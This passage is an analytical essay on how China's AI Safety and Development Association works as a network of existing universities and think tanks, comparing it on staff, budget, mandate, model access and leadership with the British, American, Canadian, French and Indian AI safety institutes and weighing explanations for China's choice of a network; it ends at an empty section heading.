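# China's AI Safety and Development Association: a network of existing institutions compared with standalone AI safety institutes

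## AI safety institutes and the Chinese body that answers to the name

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a coalition of eight Chinese universities, laboratories and state think tanks. Its founders introduced it in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes (AISIs). The earliest AISIs, in Britain and the United States, were new government organisations, each with its own staff and head. CnAISDA instead joins existing organisations, which keep their own staff, budgets and superiors. How much this difference matters depends on what a safety institute is supposed to do.

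### What the first institutes took on

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, gives the fullest account of CnAISDA. It defines AISIs as government-backed organisations with a responsibility for reducing risks from AI. The definition has to be loose because the institutes differ a good deal. Some deal mostly with present harms such as privacy violations, biased outputs and AI-generated child abuse material. Others concentrate on catastrophic risks, such as AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure or the loss of human control over an advanced system. Catastrophic risks usually concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

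The British prime minister announced the first AI safety institute on 26 October 2023. A week later, the technology secretary told a House of Lords committee that it was the permanent form of an existing government taskforce (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). By then the first AI Safety Summit was under way at Bletchley Park. The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced a US institute in a speech there on 1 November, the news site Rappler reported. It would sit within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. China also attended the summit and signed the Bletchley Declaration, the summit's joint statement on the risks of frontier AI.

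The British founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gives the institute three functions. It was to evaluate advanced models, do basic research on AI safety, and pass information between companies, governments, academics and foreign partners. An evaluation here is a structured test of what a model can do, or how it behaves, in respect of a stated risk. The paper names four areas for the early tests:

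- whether a model gives real help to someone planning a cyberattack or a chemical or biological weapon
- harms to society such as manipulation and discrimination
- how well a model's safeguards hold up when someone tries to break them
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself

The paper argues that states should test AI models even though developers already do, because company tests follow no common standard and outsiders cannot verify them, and because tests touching on national security require secret knowledge that only governments hold. It also says the institute would not regulate, certify any system as safe, or take responsibility for decisions to release a model. So from the start, even the strongest version of a safety institute could only provide information, and its effect depended on who acted on it.

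The American design leaned more towards standards. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), the press release that announced the institute, it would help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and would provide test environments for researchers. The day after Raimondo's speech, NIST (2023) called for outside members to join a consortium that it described as a core element of the institute. In a UK government release from the end of the summit, Raimondo said that the two countries' institutes would work "in lockstep".

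*Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a 2024 study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, identified three core functions of AI safety institutes: technical research and evaluation, safety standards, and international cooperation. It found several Chinese organisations doing similar work, though China had no AI safety institute at the time.

The original British institute is now the AI Security Institute. The original American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 but kept its core work. In mid-2026 the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap*, a briefing about planned US-China talks on AI safety, described CAISI as having the US government's largest pool of expertise in testing frontier models but still no power to regulate.

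### The debut in Paris

By late 2024 the institutes had formed an international network with ten founding members, which did not include China. Some days before the next summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris, a website appeared for China's AI Safety and Development Association, which had not been formally announced. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, published on 6 February 2025 by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, gathered the available information. The website described the association as representing China in dialogue with similar institutions around the world. The summit's official list of side events called it "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute".

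The launch took place on 11 February 2025, at one of those side events. Two organisations close to the association ran the event, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), which the Tsinghua institute published the next day, reports that more than 60 experts attended. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua institute's dean, chaired the event and told the audience that the association was China's equivalent of an AISI and would represent the Chinese side in dealings with AISIs elsewhere.

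Much of the day had little to do with safety. According to the institute, the theme was progress in AI technology and its application, and one speaker from a laboratory of the industry ministry described uses of AI in Chinese farming, business and health care. Others discussed extreme risks. Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that powerful systems should pass safety evaluations before deployment, much as new drugs do. Singer and colleagues give the event a different title, on international cooperation for "AI Safety and Inclusive Development", which is also the heading of the document the association circulated there.

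Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, wrote in the *South China Morning Post* that week that the association was "established with government support", and the Tsinghua report has almost the same phrase. Neither named a ministry. Singer and colleagues found the claim credible but could not say which part of the government had given its support. Their best guess was the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency. The guess looks like a good one, because in October 2025 *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an AI Frontiers article by the same three researchers, reported that an official of the commission had publicly confirmed the government's backing. That backing establishes that the association has permission to exist and to speak abroad, but not who funds it or gives it instructions.

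### Eight members, and some notable absences

DigiChina copied the list of eight members from the website in February 2025. The same eight names appear as founders seventeen months later in the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), a report on an event CnAISDA held in Shanghai.

- Tsinghua University, in Beijing, is China's foremost university for science and engineering and has several institutes that work on AI policy.
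- Peking University, its neighbour and rival, has researchers working on alignment, the problem of getting models to do what people intend.
- The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed laboratory, does advanced AI research and hosts a yearly conference where Chinese and foreign scientists discuss safety.
- The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, also government-backed, exists mainly to advance Chinese AI, and along the way it has published widely used tests of models, some of them for dangerous capabilities.
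- The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute is a research institute associated with the computer scientist Andrew Yao, whose Chinese given name it shares.
- The Institute of Automation belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and its work includes brain-inspired AI and the ethics of AI.
- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank within the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, tests models and has a leading role in the country's main AI industry alliance.
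- The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), under the same ministry, does research for the government and provides support services to industry bodies.

Several of these organisations do the kind of work that Britain and the United States gave to their institutes. The clearest case is CAICT, which was inviting Chinese companies to register for the first batch of its 2026 assessments when the ChinAI newsletter covered the scheme in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. But the network itself does not test models, according to the Asia Society's briefing.

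CCID is an unusual member because it has little to do with AI in particular and had been a minor presence in international discussions of AI policy. It mainly coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association, and another branch of it serves the military industry. Singer and colleagues offer two explanations for its membership. CCID might do the administrative work, as it seems to do for industry associations, or it might represent the development half of the association's name, as a counterweight to members whose main interest is safety. Later evidence fits the second explanation better, since details such as CnAISDA's postal address and the listed organisers of its events suggest that Tsinghua and the Qi Zhi Institute do the administrative work. That evidence is thin, though, and CCID may have been included simply because it was available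 when its ministry wanted a second member in the association.

Two organisations that sound like obvious members are missing from the list. The first, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), works much like a safety institute for the city and seems to evaluate Chinese models. The second is a similarly named group in Shanghai. DigiChina dates the Shanghai group's launch to July 2024 and Beijing-AISI's to September 2024. Various Chinese groups were putting themselves forward for the national role at the time. CnAISDA did not absorb Beijing-AISI, which the World Internet Conference (2026) names as co-organiser of an AI safety programme that held a symposium on frontier risks in March 2026. Beijing-AISI's absence is stranger because its dean, Zeng Yi, is one of the people CnAISDA presents as its own, though he belongs to it through his post at the Institute of Automation.

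### The people, and where to reach them

In February 2025 the association's website listed ten "experts" but did not say what any of them did for the association, and it named no director. AI Frontiers later described several of the people on the site as leaders, but gave only the titles they hold elsewhere.

Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In 2024 he told a Shanghai audience that unless people act, "we are going to be eliminated" by AI. Xue Lan, a scholar of public policy, advises the State Council (China's cabinet) and chairs the national expert committee on AI governance. Fu Ying has been the association's main public voice, although its website did not mention her as of June 2025. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, she was still urging cooperation on catastrophic AI risks, according to the newsletter AI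 Safety in China. Zeng Yi studies brain-inspired AI and has warned the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Wei Kai comes from CAICT and is a different person from Wei Liang, the CAICT vice president who spoke at the launch in Paris.

Yao, Xue and Fu all work at Tsinghua. The association's telephone number and postal address are also there, and DigiChina found the university listed as the main point of contact, so a foreign official who wants to talk to CnAISDA would in practice call Tsinghua. The university was still closely involved in July 2026, when three of the four co-hosts of the Shanghai event were Tsinghua institutes.

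### Two names and an ambiguous word

The association's Chinese name, *Zhongguo rengong zhineng fazhan yu anquan yanjiu wangluo*, literally translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The official English name puts safety before development, omits "research" and replaces "network" with "association".

Singer and colleagues suspect that the word order is deliberate, with safety first for foreigners and development first at home. This is partly convincing, but the Chinese order is what one would expect in an official title, because balancing development and security is one of Xi Jinping's standing themes. The English name departs from that pattern, and its word order seems to have been a late change. In September 2024, Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", the literal translation. An anonymous website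 from the same month had the Chinese name that CnAISDA now uses, again with development first in the English. Safety was moved to the front of the English name at some point in the next five months.

Early sources did not apply the change consistently. Tsinghua's report on the launch has "Development and Safety" in its headline and "Safety and Development" in its last paragraph. Fu Ying's article, published the same week, called the body a "Network". Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders may have chosen "Association" to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which China had not joined. By July 2026, Tsinghua, at least, had settled on the present English name. The Chinese name has always used *wangluo* ("network"), which describes the body more accurately.

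The word *anquan* poses a harder problem. It means both safety and security, and Chinese has no everyday way of separating the two. National security is *guojia anquan* and cybersecurity is *wangluo anquan*. A Chinese document about AI *anquan* can therefore be about a model escaping human control, a hacker stealing data, or a chatbot saying something politically forbidden. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for example, require providers to carry out *anquan* evaluations, which focus mainly on politically sensitive content. DigiChina points out that CAICT published a framework for AI *anquan* as early as 2018, before the international field of AI safety took its present shape.

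Safety and security also overlap in English usage. The British institute's founding paper put both within its scope, and its later change of name from "Safety" to "Security" would be hard to translate into Chinese. Because of this ambiguity, the Chinese word alone does not prove an interest in catastrophic risk. The document from CnAISDA's Paris launch is better proof, since it explicitly mentions catastrophic or existential risks.

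### The record on office, staff and money

Outsiders' knowledge of CnAISDA as an organisation comes from a few observations made on particular dates. The most useful for 2026 are Tsinghua's report on the Shanghai event and a footnote in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. The footnote cites the association's website as of 1 April.

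| Date | Source | Secretariat or director | Staff and budget | Website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2025 | DigiChina | No director named; unclear whether there would be a secretariat | No details | English only, with many dead links |
| June 2025 | Singer and colleagues | No formal secretariat | No sign of dedicated staff, research teams or budget | English only |
| October 2025 | AI Frontiers | Not mentioned | No dedicated staff, no budget of its own | Still no Chinese version |
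| 1 April 2026 | MIRI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Online |
| July 2026 | Institute for AI International Governance | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The two firm statements that CnAISDA lacks staff and a budget, from June and October 2025, are less independent than they look, because the same three researchers made both. Their dozens of interviews give the statements some weight, but a Chinese body of this kind could have a few seconded staff and some ministry money without disclosing it. In June the researchers were suitably careful, writing that CnAISDA "does not currently appear" to have either.

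There is no firm statement from 2026 on whether CnAISDA has changed since 2025. The Asia Society's briefing still calls it a network of existing institutions, but cites the 2025 Carnegie paper for that description, so it is weaker evidence about 2026 than its date suggests. The Tsinghua report of July 2026 is first-hand. It calls CnAISDA a "collaborative network" and a platform for dialogue, and says that it will continue research on evaluation, help develop safety standards and represent China abroad. The report doesn't mention a new secretariat or a first director, though it would have been a natural place to do so. Most likely, the organisation in late 2026 is much as it was in 2025, with Tsinghua's institutes doing whatever administrative work there is.

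## What separates a network from a standalone institute

A useful way to tell a network from a standalone institute is to ask how much of the body would remain if its partners left. The word "network" is less informative, because standalone institutes also work through other organisations. *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, a November 2024 article by Elmgren and Guest, describes the official institutes as anchors for a wide circle of participants from government and civil society. The American institute had a consortium of outside members almost from its first day. The title "AI safety institute" also implies little about structure. The European Union's AI Office is a regulator that does almost no research, yet it represents the EU when the institutes meet.

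### Six tests

If the body were a fully standalone institute, six things would be left:

- a separate existence, in law or at least on a government's organisation chart
- staff who work for it and not for a partner
- a budget that it can spend without asking a partner
- a written mandate from someone with the authority to give one
- access to AI models under its own agreements with developers
- one head who can give orders to the people doing the work

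Staff and money matter because evaluation is expensive. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that to do the work properly, the US government would need to spend $24.6 million a year on developing evaluations and standards, and another $13.7 million a year on running the evaluations and monitoring the wider field. It put the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. A body with no money can borrow evaluators from its members, but then the members decide what to test first.

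Access to models is a separate criterion because neither staff nor money can replace it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters. For a closed model, or any model before its release, an outside evaluator depends on the developer for access. The public version may also be unsuitable for testing, since its safeguards hide some of what the model can do.

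An official mandate and a head matter most when a coalition's members disagree. Elmgren and Guest argue that dealing with foreign institutes depends on managing interests at home, and that a single body with an official mandate does this best. If two members want different things and nobody has authority over them, the coalition can only take positions that both accept.

The six tests do not include the power to regulate, because neither the British nor the American institute has it. A body can partly pass any of the tests, and partial passes are common.

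### Three ways to run a network

A body that fails most of these tests still needs someone to run it. In a 2008 article on modes of network governance, the organisation theorists Keith Provan and Patrick Kenis distinguished three ways to run a group of three or more legally independent organisations that pursue a common goal as well as their own.

In the simplest form, the members govern the network jointly, meeting formally or informally to make decisions, with no separate body to carry them out. In the lead-organisation form, one member coordinates the network's main activities, makes its key decisions and does its administration, often at its own expense. In the last form, the members or a government set up a separate administrative organisation solely to run the network. It can be as small as one facilitator or as large as an office with a director, staff and a board.

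Provan and Kenis thought that the right way to govern a network depended on how widely its members trust each other, how many there are, how far they agree on goals, and how much work must be done at the network level. Joint governance by the members suits a small group who trust each other, agree on goals, and need little central work. A lead organisation can work with weaker agreement and with trust that is mainly between each member and the leader. A separate administrative body suits networks that are larger or have demanding shared tasks.

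CnAISDA has eight members, few enough to govern it jointly, but their aims differ: some study how AI could escape human control, some build advanced models, and CCID exists to promote industry. The network's main task, representing China abroad, requires foreign contacts and diplomatic skill that most members lack. On this theory, CnAISDA ought to have a lead organisation, and the obvious candidate is Tsinghua University, which Singer and colleagues call its "intellectual and organizational nucleus".

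Tsinghua only partly fits Provan and Kenis's definition of a lead organisation. It handles enquiries and organises events, but a lead organisation also takes the key decisions, and there is no public evidence that Tsinghua does. Two of the other members are think tanks belonging to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and they seem unlikely to take instructions from a university. Tsinghua is probably better described as the host. The members presumably decide contentious matters jointly or leave them alone.

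If CCID did some of the coordinating, CnAISDA would still have the lead-organisation form, because CCID is itself a member. A secretariat, by contrast, would give CnAISDA the separate administrative body of the third form, and its own staff for the first time. Singer and colleagues suggest that Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying could form part of a secretariat if CnAISDA ever creates one.

### Britain's institute

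The AI Security Institute comes closest to passing all six tests. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it has no legal personality apart from the ministry, but it has a clear place on the government's organisation chart. Its mandate dates from the 2023 founding paper.

According to Singer and colleagues, the British institute began with £50 million a year (about $68 million) and more than 100 full-time staff. Two articles from 2026 give a rough idea of its present size. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July, gives it almost six times the funding of its American counterpart and more than three times the staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report from November, puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The ratios differ mostly because the first article uses an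 American budget of $15 million and the second uses $10 million. These figures imply a British budget of nearly $90 million and about $80 million, respectively, so it seems to have grown by between a fifth and a third in dollars since the launch.

The institute has no legal right to see a company's model, but developers give it access voluntarily. Transformer points out that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the American center. Developers normally publish such documents when they release a model, so the British testers must have had these models, or something close to them, before release.

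Britain's institute also has a single head, who at last report was an interim director. The interim director took over in September 2025 after serving as chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. None of the tests covers this kind of link, but it helps explain why the institute seems to have influence across the British government despite having no regulatory power.

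### The American center

By October 2026 CAISI had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The center is still part of NIST, within the Commerce Department.

The center is part of the government, but as of mid-2026 no statute establishes it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill on 25 June to establish it in law. According to Transformer, the bill would also raise the center's funding to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST, possibly as a separate agency within the department. Until Congress passes such a law, the center's existence and duties depend on whoever runs the executive branch.

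The center has its own budget, but it is small. IFP's figures for the 2026 fiscal year are an appropriation of up to $10 million and half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, or about $15 million in total. The Associated Press gives only $10 million, presumably because it leaves out the loan. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, which is close to the $26 million that IFP thinks a minimal version of the center would need, but far below its estimate of $84 million for one that could do everything the administration has assigned to it. The center also has few staff. If the British institute still employs somewhere in the low hundreds, Transformer's ratio implies a few dozen people, and at most about a hundred. However, Transformer reports that the center is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

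NIST's official page for the center, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, sets out a specific mandate. The center is industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial systems. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, giving priority to cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models for hidden backdoors, helps to write guidelines, and represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". The work on guidelines was still under way in late November 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for public comment on the center's draft advice about measuring uplift, the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task.

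Access to models is where the center is strongest on paper. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a release of 5 May 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to the Asia Society, OpenAI and Anthropic have arrangements with the center too. The May release sets out the terms:

- The center can test models before the public gets them, and again afterwards.
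- Developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none.
- The agreements allow testing in classified settings.
- Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and give regular feedback through a group of national security experts that the center convenes.

By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. All of this work depends on the companies' consent.

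### The executive order of June 2026

Four weeks later, the president gave a related job to other agencies. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, gave responsibility for frontier models to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had 60 days for two tasks.

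The order called for a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are in cyber operations, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify. The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and can choose those partners together with the government. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so officials might see it well over a month before the public does. The order says that none of this authorises compulsory licensing or clearance of new models.

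The center does not appear in the order. The three lead agencies must consult several officials, including the commerce secretary, through NIST's director. NIST is not among those the NSA's director consults about which models are covered. The order gives the access to "the Federal Government" without specifying which part of it does the testing.

The center is still involved in practice. According to the Asia Society, security agencies lead the classified process in coordination with the center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that the center plays a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment. But the center's mandate covers unclassified evaluations, and another agency now sets the threshold that matters most for cyber risk.

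The government has always had other evaluators besides the center. According to the Asia Society, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have been testing Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024 to see whether they might aid nuclear proliferation. The American arrangement looks like a standalone institute in the middle of a loose network, and the order has strengthened the rest of that network.

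The center does worst on the test of having one head. Two directors came and went between April and July 2026. The second, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. In October, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials of the center would move to the White House. They would report to the director of its science office and to the national cyber director, whom the commerce secretary had invited six months earlier to co-manage the center. In November, the Associated Press found that the center still had no permanent leader. Its staff therefore have an acting head at NIST and, at least informally, other superiors at the White House.

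### Canada, France and India

Singer and colleagues group CnAISDA with the institutes of Canada, France and India, which all spread their work across existing organisations. This grouping is accurate about who does the research, but it leaves out large differences in who coordinates and who pays. Those differences are clear from the terms on which the three governments founded their institutes between November 2024 and January 2025.

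Canada's institute is the least like CnAISDA. The government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. It sits inside the industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, which coordinates the work. Two older organisations do most of the research. CIFAR, a research charity already central to the national AI strategy, runs projects that academics propose. The National Research Council, a federal agency, carries out projects the government requests. The new parts in 2024 were an office and dedicated funding of about US$7 million a year. That is not very far below the American center's regular appropriation, although people call one of these bodies a network and the other a standalone institute.

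India announced its institute on 30 January 2025 and described the design as "hub and spoke". The hub is the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. The spokes are universities, research institutes and companies that take on projects. The money comes from the mission's Safe and Trusted AI component, to which the cabinet allotted about 200 million rupees (20 crore, or roughly $2.5 million) when it approved the mission in March 2024. That is small for a country of India's size, and it has to cover more than the institute. Still, a university that joins knows which office to apply to and where the funds come from. Both the office and the funds existed before the institute, which mainly added a name and an invitation to partners.

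France is the hardest case. On 31 January 2025 the government announced the National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of Artificial Intelligence, known by its French initials as INESIA. It has four members:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science
- LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing
- PEReN, a government unit that analyses digital platforms

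The government created no new legal body and announced no separate budget, so the members pay for the work from their existing budgets. At its founding, INESIA had about as little staff, funding and legal status of its own as CnAISDA.

The difference is in who directs the members. The French announcement named two offices to do this, the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which acts for the prime minister, and the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise. The secretariat has authority over at least one member, ANSSI, which is part of it. If the members disagree about what to test, an official has the job of settling the dispute, and a foreign government knows which official that is. In Provan and Kenis's terms, the two offices fill the role of a separate administrative body, so none had to be created.

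The structure of these institutes has little to do with what they study. Singer and colleagues note that when France and India announced their institutes, neither country discussed the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to keep under control. CnAISDA has less of an organisation behind it than either institute, but its launch document discussed catastrophic and existential risks.

### A scale, and CnAISDA's place on it

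The table compares the five institutes and CnAISDA on the six tests. The entries for Canada, India and France describe them at their founding, and the others are current to the dates shown.

| Body | Separate existence | Own staff | Own money | Written mandate | Own access to models | One head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (July to November 2026) | Directorate of a ministry | Yes; over 100 at launch | Roughly $80–90 million a year | Yes | Yes, voluntary | Yes; interim director appointed in September 2025 |
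| United States (November 2026) | Unit of NIST; not in statute as of mid-2026 | Yes; less than a third of Britain's | $10 million a year, plus a loan in 2026 | Yes | Yes, voluntary | Acting head; some direction from the White House |
| Canada (November 2024) | Office in a ministry | For the office; partners employ most researchers | C$50 million over five years | Yes | None announced | For the office, not for partners' research |
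| India (January 2025) | Part of a ministry's programme | The programme's | A share of about 20 crore rupees | Yes, in outline | None announced | The programme's head, for the hub only |
| France (January 2025) | No new legal body | No; members' staff | None announced | Yes | None announced | No; two government offices steer |
| CnAISDA (June 2025 to July 2026) | A name and a website | None found | None found | Only its own description of its role | None; members test models themselves | None named |

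No row is a clear pass, and "standalone" and "network" are the ends of a scale. Britain is at the standalone end. The American center is near Britain because of its staff and its agreements with developers, but it has been moving towards the middle as other agencies take over parts of its work. Canada and India are in the middle, each with a central government office and most of its researchers elsewhere. France is closer to the network end.

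The order would change somewhat if one test counted for more than the others. France has stronger authority behind it than Canada but less money, so it would rank higher if only authority counted.

CnAISDA's place does not depend on such choices, because it ranks last or ties for last on every test. It lies at the network end of the scale, some way beyond France. The most important gap is that no ministry has publicly taken on the job of steering CnAISDA, although it has the government's backing. In France, two offices took on that job. Some of the distance between the two may reflect secrecy, since the Chinese government publishes less about such arrangements than the French government does. If the National Development and Reform Commission, which confirmed the backing, turned out to be directing the network, CnAISDA would move to about where France started. If it also had a modest budget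 and a secretariat, it would begin to look like Canada's institute.

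## Why China chose a network

No official explanation of why CnAISDA is a network and not an institute had come to light by December 2026. The closest is an answer Fu Ying gave in Paris on 10 February 2025, the day before the launch, when someone asked her why China had no AI safety institute. She was speaking at a forum run by the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which she leads, published her reply five days later in *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025). She said that China already had an equivalent, that many ministries, institutions and companies there were working on AI safety, and that a network was meant to let everyone take part, share knowledge and join in dialogue abroad. Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit* also reports that she presented the name as a sign of the importance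 of collaboration.

Her answer deserves some weight because she was the founders' main public voice. But she no longer holds government office, and "everyone" was an exaggeration. The eight members include no companies and none of the safety bodies that Beijing and Shanghai had set up the year before.

Singer and colleagues give the fullest account of CnAISDA's origins, based partly on interviews. They cite no published source for the late 2024 debate over who would lead a Chinese institute and what form it would take, so their description of it presumably comes from the interviews. Other sources confirm several of the dates around that debate.

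The evidence suggests that the network was mostly a bargain among existing institutions. The scholars who wanted a Chinese AISI could offer offices and reputations but had no power to create an agency, and a network meant the government did not have to choose between them. The wish for representation abroad helps explain why the network was introduced in Paris before it was finished. Foreign examples probably had little influence on the choice.

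### From a conference panel to Paris

In June 2024, at the yearly conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), several Chinese speakers on an AI safety panel welcomed the idea of a Chinese AISI in response to comments from Max Tegmark. Singer and colleagues found no earlier sign that China might create one. That same month, Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network". It is unclear how far this network was a forerunner of CnAISDA, but the term "network" was already in use when the idea of a Chinese AISI first came up.

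In July, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua, publicly urged China to set up an institute and join the foreign ones, as Elmgren and Guest reported. Shanghai acted first, when several bureaus of the city government launched the Shanghai AI Safety and Governance Laboratory on 8 July. *AI Safety in China #17*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, describes the laboratory as a partnership between the Shanghai AI Laboratory's governance centre and a Shanghai centre that tests and certifies information security.

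Later that month, the Communist Party gave AI safety its most authoritative endorsement up to then. The Third Plenum, a meeting where the Party's leadership sets its five-year economic and social plans, adopted a decision that called for "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) noted that the decision covered many subjects and offered few specifics. The decision did not specify which risks the system should cover, but it listed the system alongside major public safety matters such as pandemics and cybersecurity. The official explainer mentioned risks to employment, privacy and the norms of international relations. A senior official from Jiangsu province went further in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, and called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose models controllable.

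Many observers took the clause as a hint that a Chinese AISI was coming, although the wording does not require one. In August, Zhuang Rongwen, head of the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator), discussed what the decision meant for his field. According to Concordia AI, he talked about standards for safety testing and emergency response, and preventing misuse such as leaks of personal data. His agency could do all of this without a new institute.

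On 3 September, Beijing's city government launched its own body, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by Zeng Yi with Wei Kai of CAICT as his deputy. The institute shortened its name to "Beijing-AISI" and hosted a meeting with the British institute in October. Elmgren and Guest thought both cities' bodies were fairly obviously seeking promotion to the national level. Websites also appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese AISI. When Elmgren and Guest published an article in November asking where China's institute was, a reader commented that it already existed and linked to a website.

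Zeng (2024) argued in a speech on 13 September (*Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation*) that China needed AI safety laboratories, research institutions and evaluation centres, as well as a network for cooperation between government, industry and academia. A slide he showed at the United Nations that month presented the research network as roughly analogous to an AISI. The anonymous website with CnAISDA's present Chinese name was also online by then, so somebody had chosen the name by the end of September, and probably the basic form too.

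More than four months passed without an announcement. DigiChina reported that in late October and early November, policy experts in Beijing were still noting that there was no official word. People guessed in private that the bureaucracy was slow or had no precedent for forming such a body, or that officials feared announcing an institute and then not being invited to join the others. DigiChina could not tell which guess was right, and no later source has settled it. The wait ended when CnAISDA's website appeared shortly before the Paris summit.

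### Five possible reasons

These events are compatible with several explanations, which make different assumptions and lead one to expect different things.

| Explanation | What it assumes | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a choice among rivals | Several bodies had serious claims, and picking one would have cost the government the others' goodwill | The main claimants are all inside, and none of them is in charge |
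| A seat abroad, quickly | Foreign institutes wanted one designated counterpart, and a new agency would have taken too long | A hurried launch, foreign work first, and more organisation later |
| Open options and intact territory | The leadership had not decided how to regulate frontier AI, and ministries would have resisted a newcomer | No powers and no testing role, while existing regulators carry on |
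| Copying Canada, France and India | The founders knew of those countries' designs before choosing their own | The choice comes after the foreign announcements, and the structure is similar |
| Experts using what they had | Scholars took the initiative, and they run institutes but cannot create agencies | Membership and administration follow the founders' own posts |

### Avoiding a choice among rivals

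Singer and colleagues favour the explanation that a coalition let the government avoid "picking winners" in a crowded field. In a later article for AI Frontiers, they call the design political pragmatism because it raised the standing of several organisations with overlapping claims to expertise.

In October 2024, IAPS named the five Chinese bodies that looked most promising as counterparts to foreign AISIs: CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI, Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. None of them covered all three areas of research, standards and international cooperation. Four months later, all except TC260 were in CnAISDA, the Tsinghua institute through its university and the others as members.

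The absence of the two city bodies, the most open contenders, is a less serious problem for the explanation than it looks, because the organisations behind them are members. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped to create the Shanghai body, belongs to the association. So do the Institute of Automation, where Zeng Yi is a professor, and CAICT, where Wei Kai works. Whoever drew up the list seems to have settled the contest between the cities by admitting the backers of both bodies instead of promoting either one.

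The prediction that nobody would be in charge is only partly correct. CnAISDA has no known director, but Tsinghua hosts it. Hosting is something of a privilege, and a government determined to treat the members equally would not have given it to one of them. The other members may have accepted this because a host has no authority over them.

### A seat abroad, quickly

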